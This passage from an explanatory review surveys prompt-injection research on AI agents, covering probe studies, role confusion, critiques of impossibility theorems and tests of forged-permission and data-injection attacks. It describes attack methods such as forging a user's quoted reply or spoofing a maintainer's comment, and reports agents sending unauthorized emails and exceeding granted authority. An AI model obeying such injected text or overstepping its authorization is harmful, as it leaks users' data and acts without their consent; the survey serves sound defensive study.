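The researchers tested the probes on attacks, tasks and developer instructions that the probes had not seen in training. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen moment with an attack above one without. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979. The models ranged from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and the signal was as strong in the smallest as in the largest.

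In the most telling test, Dong and colleagues used adaptive attacks on two of the models, repeatedly rewriting the injected text and keeping the versions that steered the agent. The probes, with no further training, scored 0.999 and 0.992. So the models' hidden states differed clearly between these attacks and ordinary tool results, even though the attacks worked.

Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap". To find its cause, they examined the reasoning that models wrote before acting at 634 moments when the probe had registered an attack. In some failures, the reasoning never mentioned the risk, and in others, the model noted the risk but this didn't affect what it did next. When the reasoning contained an effective defence, the attack failed about 93% of the time.

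Two models that had been trained to predict text, but not yet to act as assistants, also had the signal, with scores of 0.964 and 0.945. Models apparently learn to distinguish these attacks by learning to predict text in general, but they don't automatically learn to act on that distinction.

"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for this, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. A probe also doesn't show which feature it has picked up. Dong and colleagues compared each probe's ratings with the model's answers to a range of statements about its situation. In Qwen3-8B, the ratings best matched the model's answers to the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. The general statement that there was a risk of prompt injection wasn't the best match in any model. The signal in Qwen3-8B therefore looks more like comprehension of an instruction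 than suspicion of an attack.

To close the gap, Dong and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a short passage about injected instructions whenever the probe raised an alarm. On difficult attacks, the success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. Inserting the passage every time worked about as well against attacks, with success rates of 3.6% and zero, but it made the models worse at ordinary tasks. The passage itself therefore seems to have prevented the attacks, while the probe mainly kept the models from reasoning about attacks when there were none.

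Both versions show that these models could resist many of the attacks without understanding any less. They needed to be prompted to consider whether an instruction was legitimate before acting, which is roughly what the interruption reflex does for the drive-through worker. The three models least often steered by attacks may already do something similar. In those models, the probe's ratings best matched statements about whether injected instructions were influencing the model's own plans. This is only a hint, because there were just eight models and they differ in many other ways.

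### Who seems to be speaking

If a model's hidden states register an embedded instruction, something else must explain why the model follows it. One explanation is that the model treats the instruction as though it came from the user. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes to measure this. They took ordinary web text without instructions and labelled each passage in turn as coming from the user, a tool or another source. Since the words stayed the same, a probe could learn only how the label changed the hidden states.

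They then tested the probes on text whose style did not match its label. In one model, the probes scored text that was written like a user's message but labeled as tool output as 88% user and 9% tool. The model identified the speaker mostly by the text's style.

Agents obeyed injected instructions more often when this confusion was greater. In 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. The probes took these measurements before the model had written anything. In related experiments, injected text was far less effective when it was reworded to keep its meaning but no longer resemble a trusted source, which suggests that the confusion helps cause the obedience.

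Ye and colleagues go too far in concluding that the boundary between trusted and untrusted text "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's hidden states. The hidden states of gpt-oss-20b, which both they and Dong and colleagues studied, contained enough information to pick out tool results with an attack in them. In *ASIDE*, too, a simple classifier could reliably tell instructions from data in standard models after several layers of processing, even when the data contained instructions.

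The two findings are compatible because a hidden state can carry many pieces of information at once. A model can register that a tool result contains a directive and also represent the directive as the user's own words. Its response depends on which of these has more influence. On the hardest tests, attacks steered gpt-oss-20b 44% of the time.

Understanding the stranger's email is therefore only part of the danger for the inbox assistant. The assistant may recognize that an email is telling it to forward the invoices, and forward them anyway because the sentence reads like something the user would say.

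## Whether a shared representation makes injection unavoidable

In their 2026 paper, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, independent researchers Dewank Pant, Shruti Lohani and Avijit Kumar argue that no amount of training can make a model perfectly safe if it processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way. They present this architectural argument as a theorem. More training might still teach the inbox assistant to tell the user's instructions from a stranger's imitation of them.

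### Same meaning, different encoding

Pant and colleagues treat a model as a function that reads trusted text s followed by untrusted text u, and gives a probability to each possible action. They focus on decisions that carry authority, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or save something to memory. A model has semantic-faithful control if, whenever two untrusted texts u and u′ mean the same thing,

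P(decision | s, u) = P(decision | s, u′)

for every decision of this kind and every trusted text s. The assistant's decisions may depend on what an email means, but not on how its author encoded it. Two texts count as meaning the same if, for example, one is a copy of the other in a different character code, or has a string of meaningless characters at the end.

If the assistant ignores the stranger's request in ordinary English but forwards the invoices when he adds a meaningless string, it lacks semantic-faithful control. Pant and colleagues cite real examples of such failures from 2023, when Zou and colleagues found strings that made several safety-trained models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

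The definition requires the two probabilities to be exactly equal. If the string raises the chance of sending the invoices from one in a billion to two in a billion, the assistant fails the definition just as it would if the chance rose to 100%.

### Telling whose words they are

The proof begins with provenance, meaning where a piece of text came from and whose authority it carries. Suppose a program sees a single representation from inside the model, either a token's embedding or a later hidden state, and has to guess whether it belongs to trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally common, the lowest error rate that any such program can achieve is

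error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of representations for trusted and untrusted text. It is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of representations. TV is 1 if trusted and untrusted text never produce the same representation, and 0 if they produce every representation equally often.

For example, suppose 99% of the representations of trusted text fall in a certain region, and only 1% of the representations of untrusted text do. If no other region separates them better, TV is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the lowest possible error is ½ × (1 − 0.98) = 0.01, or 1%. A program can achieve this error rate by guessing "trusted" inside the region and "untrusted" outside it.

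The proof requires only an error above zero, so any overlap is enough. Embeddings overlap because a word has the same embedding whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues compared a collection of developers' instructions with 50,000 user messages and found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the instructions, depending on the model, also appeared in the messages.

This overlap matters little by itself, because nobody needs to identify an email's author from a single word such as "the". A program that made independent errors on 1% of tokens would be wrong only about once in 100,000 times if it took a majority vote over five of them. But the errors in a real email wouldn't be independent, because the stranger can make all of it sound like the user. Pant and colleagues extend the formula to whole sequences that an attacker has chosen. They expect TV to shrink as the attacker's resources grow,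 but don't prove this.

However, the stranger can't choose where the software puts his email, and the model processes each token's position as well as its content. Pant and colleagues reply that a token's position doesn't show who wrote it, and that an attacker can type imitations of the markers that separate sources. But developers can prevent this, as in *StruQ* (2024), where the software reserves special tokens as markers and removes them from outside data before the model reads it.

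If a stranger can't forge the markers, the text up to any point determines whose text comes next. A standard model preserves this information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. For any two prompts, a randomly initialised model has zero probability of having parameters that cause a collision, and ordinary training doesn't produce such parameters. The researchers found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and they reconstructed exact prompts from hidden states.

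Together, these results suggest that the lowest possible error for hidden states is zero. If a hidden state identifies all the text up to its token, and that text includes reliable markers, then no trusted token can have the same hidden state as an untrusted one, though rounding inside a computer could create exceptions. Pant and colleagues need the error to be above zero, but for hidden states they simply assume that the two distributions overlap. By their own formula, this is equivalent to assuming what they need to prove.

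The paper defends its assumption of overlap by arguing that a model otherwise couldn't process user input in the same space as instructions. But two sets of points can share a space without overlapping, as two neighbourhoods share a city. The paper also reports that the distance between the hidden states for instructions and user messages in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.61 at the earliest layer tested, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31, and it treats these values as evidence of overlap. However, the distance measure it uses, maximum mean discrepancy, can give values like these for sets that don't overlap at all.

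A model may still fail to use the information in its hidden states. In the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, a passage's style could override its label, and its position could also mislead the model. The further a passage was from the start of the context, the less it registered as the developer's rules, and adding the proper label made no difference. Role confusion is a real problem, but it comes from how models have learned to use the information, and the formula doesn't show that they must keep using it that way.

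### From the email to the mail program

The next part of the proof concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. At each layer, the model updates a token's hidden state by adding up information from the tokens before it, with a weight for each. Pant and colleagues split this sum in two:

update = Σ (weight × information from trusted tokens) + Σ (weight × information from untrusted tokens)

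If the untrusted tokens have any weight at all, the stranger's email enters the calculation that ends in a decision about the mail program.

This is true of any assistant with this design that can summarise emails. But the equation shows only that the email can influence what the assistant does, and some influence is legitimate. If a colleague writes that a meeting has moved to Tuesday, the user may want the assistant to change her calendar. The equation doesn't distinguish that change from sending the invoices to a stranger.

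### More encodings than anyone can test

The last part of the proof concerns training. A stranger can write the same message in a vast number of ways, by changing the language, spelling or character encoding, or by adding meaningless strings. Developers can train and test a model on only some of these versions, and good behaviour on those doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest unless the architecture forces the model to treat them all alike.

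So far, this is correct. But Pant and colleagues then conclude that the model treats some pair of equivalent messages differently, which doesn't follow. A child who has practised a few hundred additions hasn't proved that she can do every sum, but that doesn't mean there is one she will get wrong.

Another result in the paper comes closer to filling this gap. Under mild assumptions, a change of encoding that alters the hidden state behind a decision will almost always also alter the probabilities of the possible actions. The probabilities under the two encodings are therefore very unlikely to be exactly equal in practice, but they could differ by as little as one in a billion.

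The theorem therefore gives no failure rate. Chen and colleagues' model and the earlier Meta-SecAlign both give trusted and untrusted text the same embeddings, yet attackers with 800 attempts per task succeeded about nine times as often against Meta-SecAlign. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) also think that defences inside the model can't offer a guarantee, but they add that this doesn't mean such defences always fail.

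Pant and colleagues ran a small test of five kinds of attack on two models. Both models refused every time. Ten refusals are weak evidence of safety, since a model that complied with a quarter of attacks would still refuse ten in a row about 6% of the time. The attacks changed the length and wording of the replies, but the researchers acknowledge that these changes don't violate semantic-faithful control, because the models still refused.

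### An order in plain English

A more basic problem with semantic-faithful control as a definition of security is that an insecure assistant can satisfy it. An assistant that forwards the invoices to anyone who asks, whether in English, French or code, has perfect semantic-faithful control because its decision depends only on what the email means. Yet any stranger can get the user's invoices by asking for them.

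Pant and colleagues allow a broader definition of "the same meaning", in which two emails are equivalent if they contain the same task-relevant information. For a summary, an email with the stranger's order might then count as equivalent to the same email without it, so the order could not affect the assistant's use of tools. This definition would cover ordinary prompt injection. But somebody would have to decide which content is relevant to each task, and the answer would change if the user asked the assistant to do whatever the accountant's last email says.

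The proof also doesn't show that knowing a text's source would be enough. An assistant could satisfy the definition by ignoring all untrusted text when it makes decisions, which would require knowing which text was untrusted. But if it had to take account of what the emails mean, it could know who wrote each one and still respond differently to two encodings of the same message.

A definition based on what an attacker gains avoids some of these problems. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is insecure if an attacker can use an injected instruction to learn something about the user's data that they could not learn by sending any email to the reference agent.

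In one of Dongol's examples, Alice has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger who orders it to send the calendar gains nothing, because he could have got it by requesting a meeting. But if he also gets the assistant to include a password-reset code, he has caused a leak. On this definition, an assistant whose plan was only to summarise the inbox is insecure if it sends the invoices, even if the stranger asked for them plainly.

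Dongol also gives a computer-checked proof that a program outside the model can prevent leaks of this kind. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the program has to permanently withdraw every tool that an injected instruction could call. The proof covers agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, and injected instructions that each make a single call. It doesn't cover injected instructions that do damage without leaking anything, such as an order to delete a file.

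### What the theorem leaves out

Pant and colleagues exclude several kinds of system from their theorem. One uses separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, and lets the results interact only through a restricted interface. Another uses a hard mask to keep untrusted text from reaching the parts of the model that make decisions. In a third, a program outside the model decides which tools the model may use and what it may save to memory. They also exclude models in which every token carries a permanent label that no author can change.

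They cite the rotated embeddings in *ASIDE* as an early example of such a label. But models with rotated embeddings still obey some injected instructions. Zverev and colleagues found that rotation lowered the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% in one test, but only from 45% to 36% in another. A model may therefore meet none of the theorem's conditions and still be easy to steer, so the conditions don't separate vulnerable models from safe ones.

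A model can also become much harder to steer without anything that strictly blocks the stranger's text:

- Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give each token one of four labels for its source, and let the model learn how much attention to pay across sources. Attack success was close to zero on four sets of attacks.
- Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, trained small gates that turn down the attention paid to untrusted text. The best attack that relied only on the model's outputs succeeded 97% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and 10% of the time with the gates. Attackers with access to the model's internals could still reach 50%, but needed about three times as much computing power.

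Neither design offers a guarantee, since both depend on numbers that the model learned in training.

Guarantees are easier to get for actions than for text. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) puts an ordinary program in charge of actions and has it check only the source of a request. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text can't authorise an action in this system, but could only measure how well the written answers resist injection. The defence worked 94% of the time on new attacks and 87% when the attackers adapted.

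### Screening the email first

A filter that cleans each email before the assistant reads it would also be outside the model. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that one kind of filter can't work perfectly. They assume every prompt has a danger score and is safe if that score is below some threshold, say 0.5. The filter must leave safe prompts unchanged and rewrite similar prompts in similar ways. They also assume you can move from any prompt to any other without a jump.

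Suppose a series of prompts scores 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, approaching a prompt that scores exactly 0.5. The filter leaves every prompt in the series unchanged because they are all safe. Since it can't make a sudden change, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged. That prompt isn't safe, so the filter has failed.

The proof is correct and computer-checked, but it rules out very little. The prompt that gets through is exactly on the threshold, and to show that more dangerous prompts get through, Bhatt and colleagues have to assume that danger rises steeply nearby. Text also changes in jumps, one character at a time, and a filter can block an email outright. Bhatt and colleagues state that the result doesn't cover blocklists, classifiers, human review, better training or changes to the model itself.

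They also have a version for discrete prompts, where a filter that makes every prompt safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. But a user would hardly object if the filter replaced two hostile emails with the same blank page.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a different proof, which relies on standard assumptions from cryptography. It shows that filters face severe computational barriers to catching all harmful prompts and responses, and concludes that a system can't leave judgement to a filter outside the model. The advice from Pant and colleagues to enforce security from outside can still hold, because a rule such as one against sending attachments to unknown addresses doesn't require judging whether an email is harmful.

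### Buffer overflows and databases

Computer security has dealt with confusions between commands and data before. This table is based on a comparison by Narisetty and colleagues.

| Vulnerability | What the attacker's data gets into | What fixed or contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | The memory that controls a program | Limits on length, memory that can't run as code |
| SQL injection | A database command | Parameterised queries |
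| Cross-site scripting | The code of a web page | Encoding the output, rules on where code may come from |
| Prompt injection | The text that a model acts on | No fix yet |

In a buffer overflow, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input such as a name, and an attacker sends one that is too long to fit. The excess overwrites the neighbouring memory, which may include the record of what the program should do next, and the computer can end up running the attacker's data as code. Pant and colleagues note that it took about thirty years to bring buffer overflows under control. In 2003, AMD introduced processors that could mark an area of memory as data and refuse to run it. Attackers responded by reusing code that was already in memory. Newer programming languages such as Rust prevent most buffer overflows.

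Pant and colleagues expect prompt injection to need a similar combination of defences, though they offer the comparison as an illustration, not as part of the proof. The comparison doesn't hold inside the model. A processor can block data from being run because reading and running are different operations. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token, and uses it both to summarise the stranger's email and to follow the instructions in it. Other software has a separate action to block only when the model calls a tool.

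SQL injection had a cleaner solution because SQL has a grammar. With a parameterised query, the database works out the structure of a command before it receives the visitor's text, so the text can only fill a gap in that structure. Narisetty and colleagues point out that natural language has no grammar of this kind. "Forward the invoices to this address" is the same sentence whether it is a user's request, a stranger's order or a quotation in a complaint about fraud.

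Reserved markers supply some of the missing grammar by showing where an email begins and ends. But they cannot change the fact that the assistant has to understand an email to summarise it, whereas a database can store a visitor's text without understanding it.

David C therefore prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that is tricked into misusing them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage. He also argues against waiting for a perfect solution. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and he fears that companies will make the same mistake with language models.

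### A fact about understanding or about transformers

The theorem bears on only one of the four meanings of "unavoidable", that failure is always possible in principle, and it supports a weaker version of that claim. It gives a reason to think that training alone can't guarantee safety, but not that every model has some email that would make it send the invoices. It doesn't show that the failure rate must be too high for use, that safer models must be less useful, or that more capable models must be easier to steer.

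The theorem's conditions don't include understanding. Even a tiny language model that could barely form a sentence would meet them if it had the usual architecture and made its own decisions about tools. If another program made those decisions, the conditions wouldn't be met, however capable the model was.

Even if understanding requires a shared representation, permission to act doesn't have to depend on it. To answer "When is my meeting?", an assistant has to combine the user's question with what a colleague wrote, but only where it works out the answer. Whether it may send a file can depend on something else.

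The point about finite training, however, applies to more than transformers. A human clerk has also learned from a limited number of examples, and no employer could test her on every way of phrasing a fraudulent request. Even if she knew who had written each letter, she would still have to decide whether to believe it.

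## Claims that a reader cannot check

Suppose the inbox assistant never mistakes a stranger's words for the user's. An email arrives from an unknown address, saying that the user's accountant asked for the invoices this morning, is travelling, and needs them sent to this address by noon. The assistant knows that the sender is a stranger with no authority over it. It still has to decide whether to believe the email, because if the email is true, the user would want the accountant to have the invoices.

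Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that many injections are false claims of this kind. Separating instructions from data doesn't stop them, because a false claim is data. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses "judgment manipulation" for attacks that exploit an agent's need to read outside material to make decisions.

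Real attackers seem to be moving toward claims that a reader cannot check. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), smarter models became less likely to follow crude commands, and the most effective attacks came to resemble social engineering, the tricks that con artists use on people. To catch such an attack, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the information it would need.

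### A refund that somebody has already approved

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse these claims using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum developed. According to the theory, the norms of a setting determine whether it is appropriate to pass on information. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to her employer, although the results are the same. Five parameters describe each flow of information:

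- the sender
- the receiver
- the subject, meaning whom or what the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition for passing it on, such as the patient's consent

One of their examples is an email saying that a refund was already approved. Suppose a customer sends this email to a shop's assistant, and the shop pays refunds only when a manager has agreed. The sender is the customer, the receiver is the assistant, the subject is the customer's order, and the type of information is a request for payment. The transmission principle is the manager's approval, and the customer lies only about this. He claims that the shop's rule has already been followed, rather than asking the assistant to break it.

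An attacker could also lie about any of the other parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an assistant that arranges a holiday by negotiating with a booking company's agent.

| Parameter | What the other agent might misrepresent |
|---|---|
| Sender | It passes on a demand from an insurer that may never have made one |
| Receiver | It sends a deposit to a "payments partner" that is really another company |
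| Subject | It adds the user's spouse to a contract without the spouse's agreement |
| Type of information | It describes a non-refundable deposit as a temporary hold |
| Transmission principle | It cites a "standard protocol" that the assistant can't look up |

Older attacks fit the scheme as well. Text that imitates the developer's formatting, for example, makes a false claim about the sender.

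Even when the assistant has all five parameters right, an attacker can mislead it about what the user would want. An email might ask it to confirm a meeting and say that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take his business elsewhere. If that is true, the user will be glad that the assistant confirmed.

A rule against following any outside instruction would prevent some of these attacks, but it would also stop the assistant from doing things it should do. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe. The agent should follow the line "bake at 350°F" but not a line telling it to email out all the user's data. Both come from the same web page, so the agent has to consider what the user authorised.

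### The same email in two situations

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also have a formal argument, which compares a situation where the accountant asked for the invoices, so sending them is right, with one where the stranger invented the story, so sending them is wrong. Everything the assistant can observe is the same in both, including the email, its memory of past work and the results of any checks it can make.

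The assistant's decision can depend only on what it observes. Whatever policy it follows, it must therefore send the invoices with the same probability, q, in both situations. If the story is false, it makes a mistake with probability q. If the story is true, it makes a mistake by refusing, with probability 1 − q. So

P(send | story false) + P(refuse | story true) = q + (1 − q) = 1

At least one of the two error rates must be 50% or more. Better training or greater intelligence can't reduce their sum, because the proof requires only that the assistant observes the same things in both situations.

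This doesn't mean half of all attacks succeed. An assistant that never sends invoices is completely safe from this attack, but it also refuses every real accountant who writes from a new address.

The best value of q depends on how common the attack is and how much each mistake costs. Let a be the share of such emails that are fraudulent, L the loss when a thief gets the invoices, and D the cost of the delay when the assistant refuses a real accountant. The average cost per email is

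a × q × L + (1 − a) × (1 − q) × D

Suppose that 1 in 100 of these emails is fraudulent, a theft costs $20,000 and a delay costs $50.

| Policy | Average cost per email |
|---|---|
| Always send (q = 1) | 0.01 × $20,000 = $200 |
| Send half the time (q = 0.5) | $124.75 |
| Never send (q = 0) | 0.99 × $50 = $49.50 |

The assistant should refuse in this case. Because a theft costs 400 times as much as a delay, it should send the invoices only if fewer than about 1 in 400 of these emails were fraudulent. But if the email only asked it to confirm a meeting, and a false confirmation cost $100, always confirming would cost $1 per email, while always refusing would still cost $49.50. A policy of always saying yes would also lead to more attacks if strangers learned about it.

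The theorem applies only if an assistant faces two situations that it can't tell apart, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. It doesn't show that every assistant will. That depends on what the assistant can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies, and the theorem doesn't establish which norm is correct. If a trusted source tells the assistant whether the accountant made the request, the assistant can tell the two situations apart and the theorem doesn't apply.

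They also argue informally that such pairs will keep turning up, because attackers can invent endless stories and each kind of check covers only some of them. This is a plausible prediction about attackers and the people who build defences, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The proof applies equally to people. A new secretary who receives the same email and has no way to reach the accountant faces the same two error rates. Criminals exploit this in business email compromise, where they pose as an executive or a supplier to get a company to pay them. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, puts the 2025 losses at $3 billion.

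The proof doesn't require any understanding either. A simple program that pays every bill with a valid order number would also pay a thief who obtained a number and sent a bill. The limit applies to anything that acts on information it can't check, so it doesn't result from general understanding. However, a reader that understands more kinds of claims may act on more claims it can't check.

### Forged permission

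To test how models handle such claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian set up Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an email assistant that could send messages. In each of 150 scenarios, the user asked for something that didn't involve sending messages, such as a summary of emails about training. The same model also played the attacker. It wrote emails designed to make a reply seem appropriate without directly ordering one, and revised them using feedback. It had three runs of up to 15 attempts at each scenario.

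When the attacker optimised the emails, the assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% (one scenario in 150) for unoptimised emails. The optimised emails also worked better than the unoptimised ones on models that weren't used to develop them. The success rate rose from 8.0% to 63.3% for GPT-5.4, from 32.7% to 89.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 49.7% to 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

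The most common successful trick was forging an earlier message from the user. In one scenario, the assistant recognised the unoptimised email as an injection because the sender only claimed that the user had given permission. The optimised email quoted a forged reply in which the user gave permission herself, and the assistant reasoned that she had "explicitly stated" it. Part of the mistake was about who wrote the reply, since the only evidence that the user had written it was inside a stranger's email.

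Persistence explains only some of the increase, because the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. Much of the attacking model's success came from forging messages from the user, which the researchers had advised it to do.

The assistant also had no good way to check whether the quoted reply was real. Its instructions were to send emails when appropriate without asking the user first. It might have done better if it could have searched the user's sent mail for the reply. The theorem doesn't predict the attack's success rate of 96.7%, because the rate would have been zero against an assistant that always refused. The experiment shows that current models accept forged permission far too readily, at least for actions as minor as confirming that somebody has completed a training course.

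In another test, the attacker was supposed to use persuasion without forging anything, for instance by saying that all the other departments had already replied. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as tentative because the attacking model often broke the rules by claiming that the user had agreed.

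### Knowing what the job is

An assistant can also exceed its authority when nobody lies to it. In another 300 scenarios, the user authorized the assistant to handle certain requests from a particular person, who then asked for something the user hadn't authorized. In some tests, that person first made one to ten ordinary requests.

| Model | Carried out the excessive request: no history | With history |
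|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The models still carried out more than 90% of ordinary requests, so they hadn't just become reluctant to act. An assistant can compare a new request with past ones, which lets it distinguish situations that would look the same to a newcomer. That may be one reason an experienced secretary is harder to fool than a new one. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges could teach the assistant a false idea of what is normal.

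In 100 further scenarios, a colleague made two requests in the same message. One was within the assistant's authority, such as updating a project tracker, and the other was to send an outsider an email that the user hadn't approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the email 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34%, and GPT-5.2 65%. When the user also said that outside communication needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

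Stating the rule was therefore enough for two of the three models. In practice, users often give an assistant a job casually and don't think of every rule it might need. They can also make the rules so strict that the assistant refuses things they wanted it to do. Training models to ignore instructions in data can have a similar drawback, as the researchers found when they tested SecAlign.

### False data without an instruction

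An attacker can also corrupt the facts that an assistant relies on to decide whom to believe. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide the data an agent reads into trusted data T, such as the sender's address that the mail program fills in, and untrusted data U, such as the body of the email. In agent data injection, the attacker puts text A into the untrusted part, and the model responds almost as if it were in the trusted part:

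model(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ model(I, (T + A, U))

Here I stands for the instructions, which the attack leaves alone. The agent still does what the user asked, but with false information.

For example, a software developer might ask a coding agent to apply a fix only if the project's maintainer recommended it. A stranger posts a comment formatted so that part of it looks like a separate comment by the maintainer. The agent checks who made the recommendation, as the developer wanted, but wrongly concludes that it was the maintainer and runs the stranger's command. Choi and colleagues found this weakness in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and reported it to the companies that make them.

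All three programs ask the user before running a command. But they justified the command as recommended by the maintainer, so the user was likely to approve it. Asking for approval does little good if the user relies on the agent's account of the facts.

Choi and colleagues tested 108 of these attacks on AgentDojo, using GPT-5.2. With no added defences, the attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, while 935 ordinary instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the instruction injections came from an existing collection that developers have had time to train against. The results still show that a model can be good at ignoring familiar embedded commands and yet be easy to steer with false data.

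Many of these lies, unlike the story about the accountant, are easy to check because the mail program records who sent each email. One defence adds a random code to the names of the fields, such as the sender field, so that an attacker can't forge a field convincingly. It lowered the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list, such as a payment that the agent then included in a total. A stricter defence, which tracked where every piece of data came from and what it influenced, stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks.

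### Misled by true statements

Checking each statement doesn't help if the attacker says only true things. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) used a model to select and arrange true reports about real news events so that they suggested a rumour without stating it. One set of posts about the siege of a café in Sydney mentioned hostages visible through the windows and a count of 13 people. None of the posts stated that there were 13 hostages, but most of the agents that read them accepted the claim.

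The researchers tested 14 models on 1,090 false or unverified rumours. Twelve of the models accepted them more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% even when five agents took a majority vote or another model reviewed their reports. All five agents had read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence.

The agents had to call each rumour true or false. Some might have chosen "unsure" if they had been able to, as people did in Street and Kingstone's experiment with video clips. Most of the models were also small or several generations old.

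Hu and colleagues then added a monitor that checked whether any single post established the claim, and warned the agent if none did. For example, an official notice would establish that an airport has closed, while posts about delayed flights and crowded terminals may only suggest it. With the warning and the option to answer "uncertain", agents made the right decision 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more often.

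Part of this improvement may come from agents becoming more sceptical of every claim. Of the 238 claims in the test, 158 were rumours, so an agent that rejected every claim would have been right 66% of the time. No agent with the monitor scored above 77%. The monitor also found direct support for only 38.8% of the true claims, so its warnings could lead agents to reject the other true claims.

Several of the same researchers found a related weakness in newer models. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, questions about medical research and computer code. They then added one sentence that the evidence supported but that invited a wrong conclusion. With ten tries per question, they overturned an average of 54.9% of the correct answers from proprietary models and 80.0% of those from models with downloadable weights. The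 downloadable models averaged 54.4% on the code questions before the attack, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so many of their overturned answers on those questions may have been lucky guesses.

The theorem about indistinguishable situations doesn't make these mistakes unavoidable. An agent could have noticed from the posts alone that none of them gave the number of hostages. Better reasoning could therefore prevent many of these errors, though it can't establish whether the accountant wrote this morning.

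### Acting without believing

According to step 3 of the argument, a claim that a reader has accepted can influence the reader's actions before the reader has checked it. The research on validation weakened this step for claims that contradict what a reader knows, because readers reject those almost immediately. But the story about the accountant doesn't contradict anything the assistant knows. If the assistant can't check the story by noon and sends the invoices anyway, it has acted on an unchecked claim.

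This version of step 3 doesn't depend on Gilbert's theory, because a reader can act on a claim without believing it, as long as the claim seems likely enough. The assistant could read the story without believing it, put the chance of fraud at 1%, and send the invoices because it misjudged how harmful a mistake would be.

A model's expressed doubt about a claim isn't a reliable safeguard, because the model may act on the claim anyway. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedules. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and then a user asked it to act on the notice. When the rating was 3 or less, the models still took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases. They may have been obeying the user despite their doubts, or their ratings may not have reflected what they believed.

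Asking for the rating made the models take the harmful action less often, by 15 percentage points on average. Dong and colleagues got a similar effect by prompting agents to consider whether an instruction was legitimate.

Kanaan and colleagues also tested a genuine counterpart to each false notice, so we can add the rates of the two kinds of error, as in the theorem. We would expect a total of 1 if a model couldn't tell the false notices from the genuine ones at all.

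| Model | Acted on false notices | Failed to act on genuine ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 0% | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 11% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, after a warning | 7% | 52% | 0.59 |

Qwen3-14B did almost everything the user asked, so it treated the two kinds of notice almost the same way. Gemini 3.6 Flash partly distinguished them. A warning about false information made it much safer, but the total rose because it also stopped acting on many genuine notices. The warning mainly made the model less likely to act.

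### What checking can repair

A check is useful if its result would differ between the two situations. The shop's records show whether a manager approved the refund. The user's sent mail shows whether she wrote the message the stranger quoted. A call to the accountant's usual number would show who wants the invoices.

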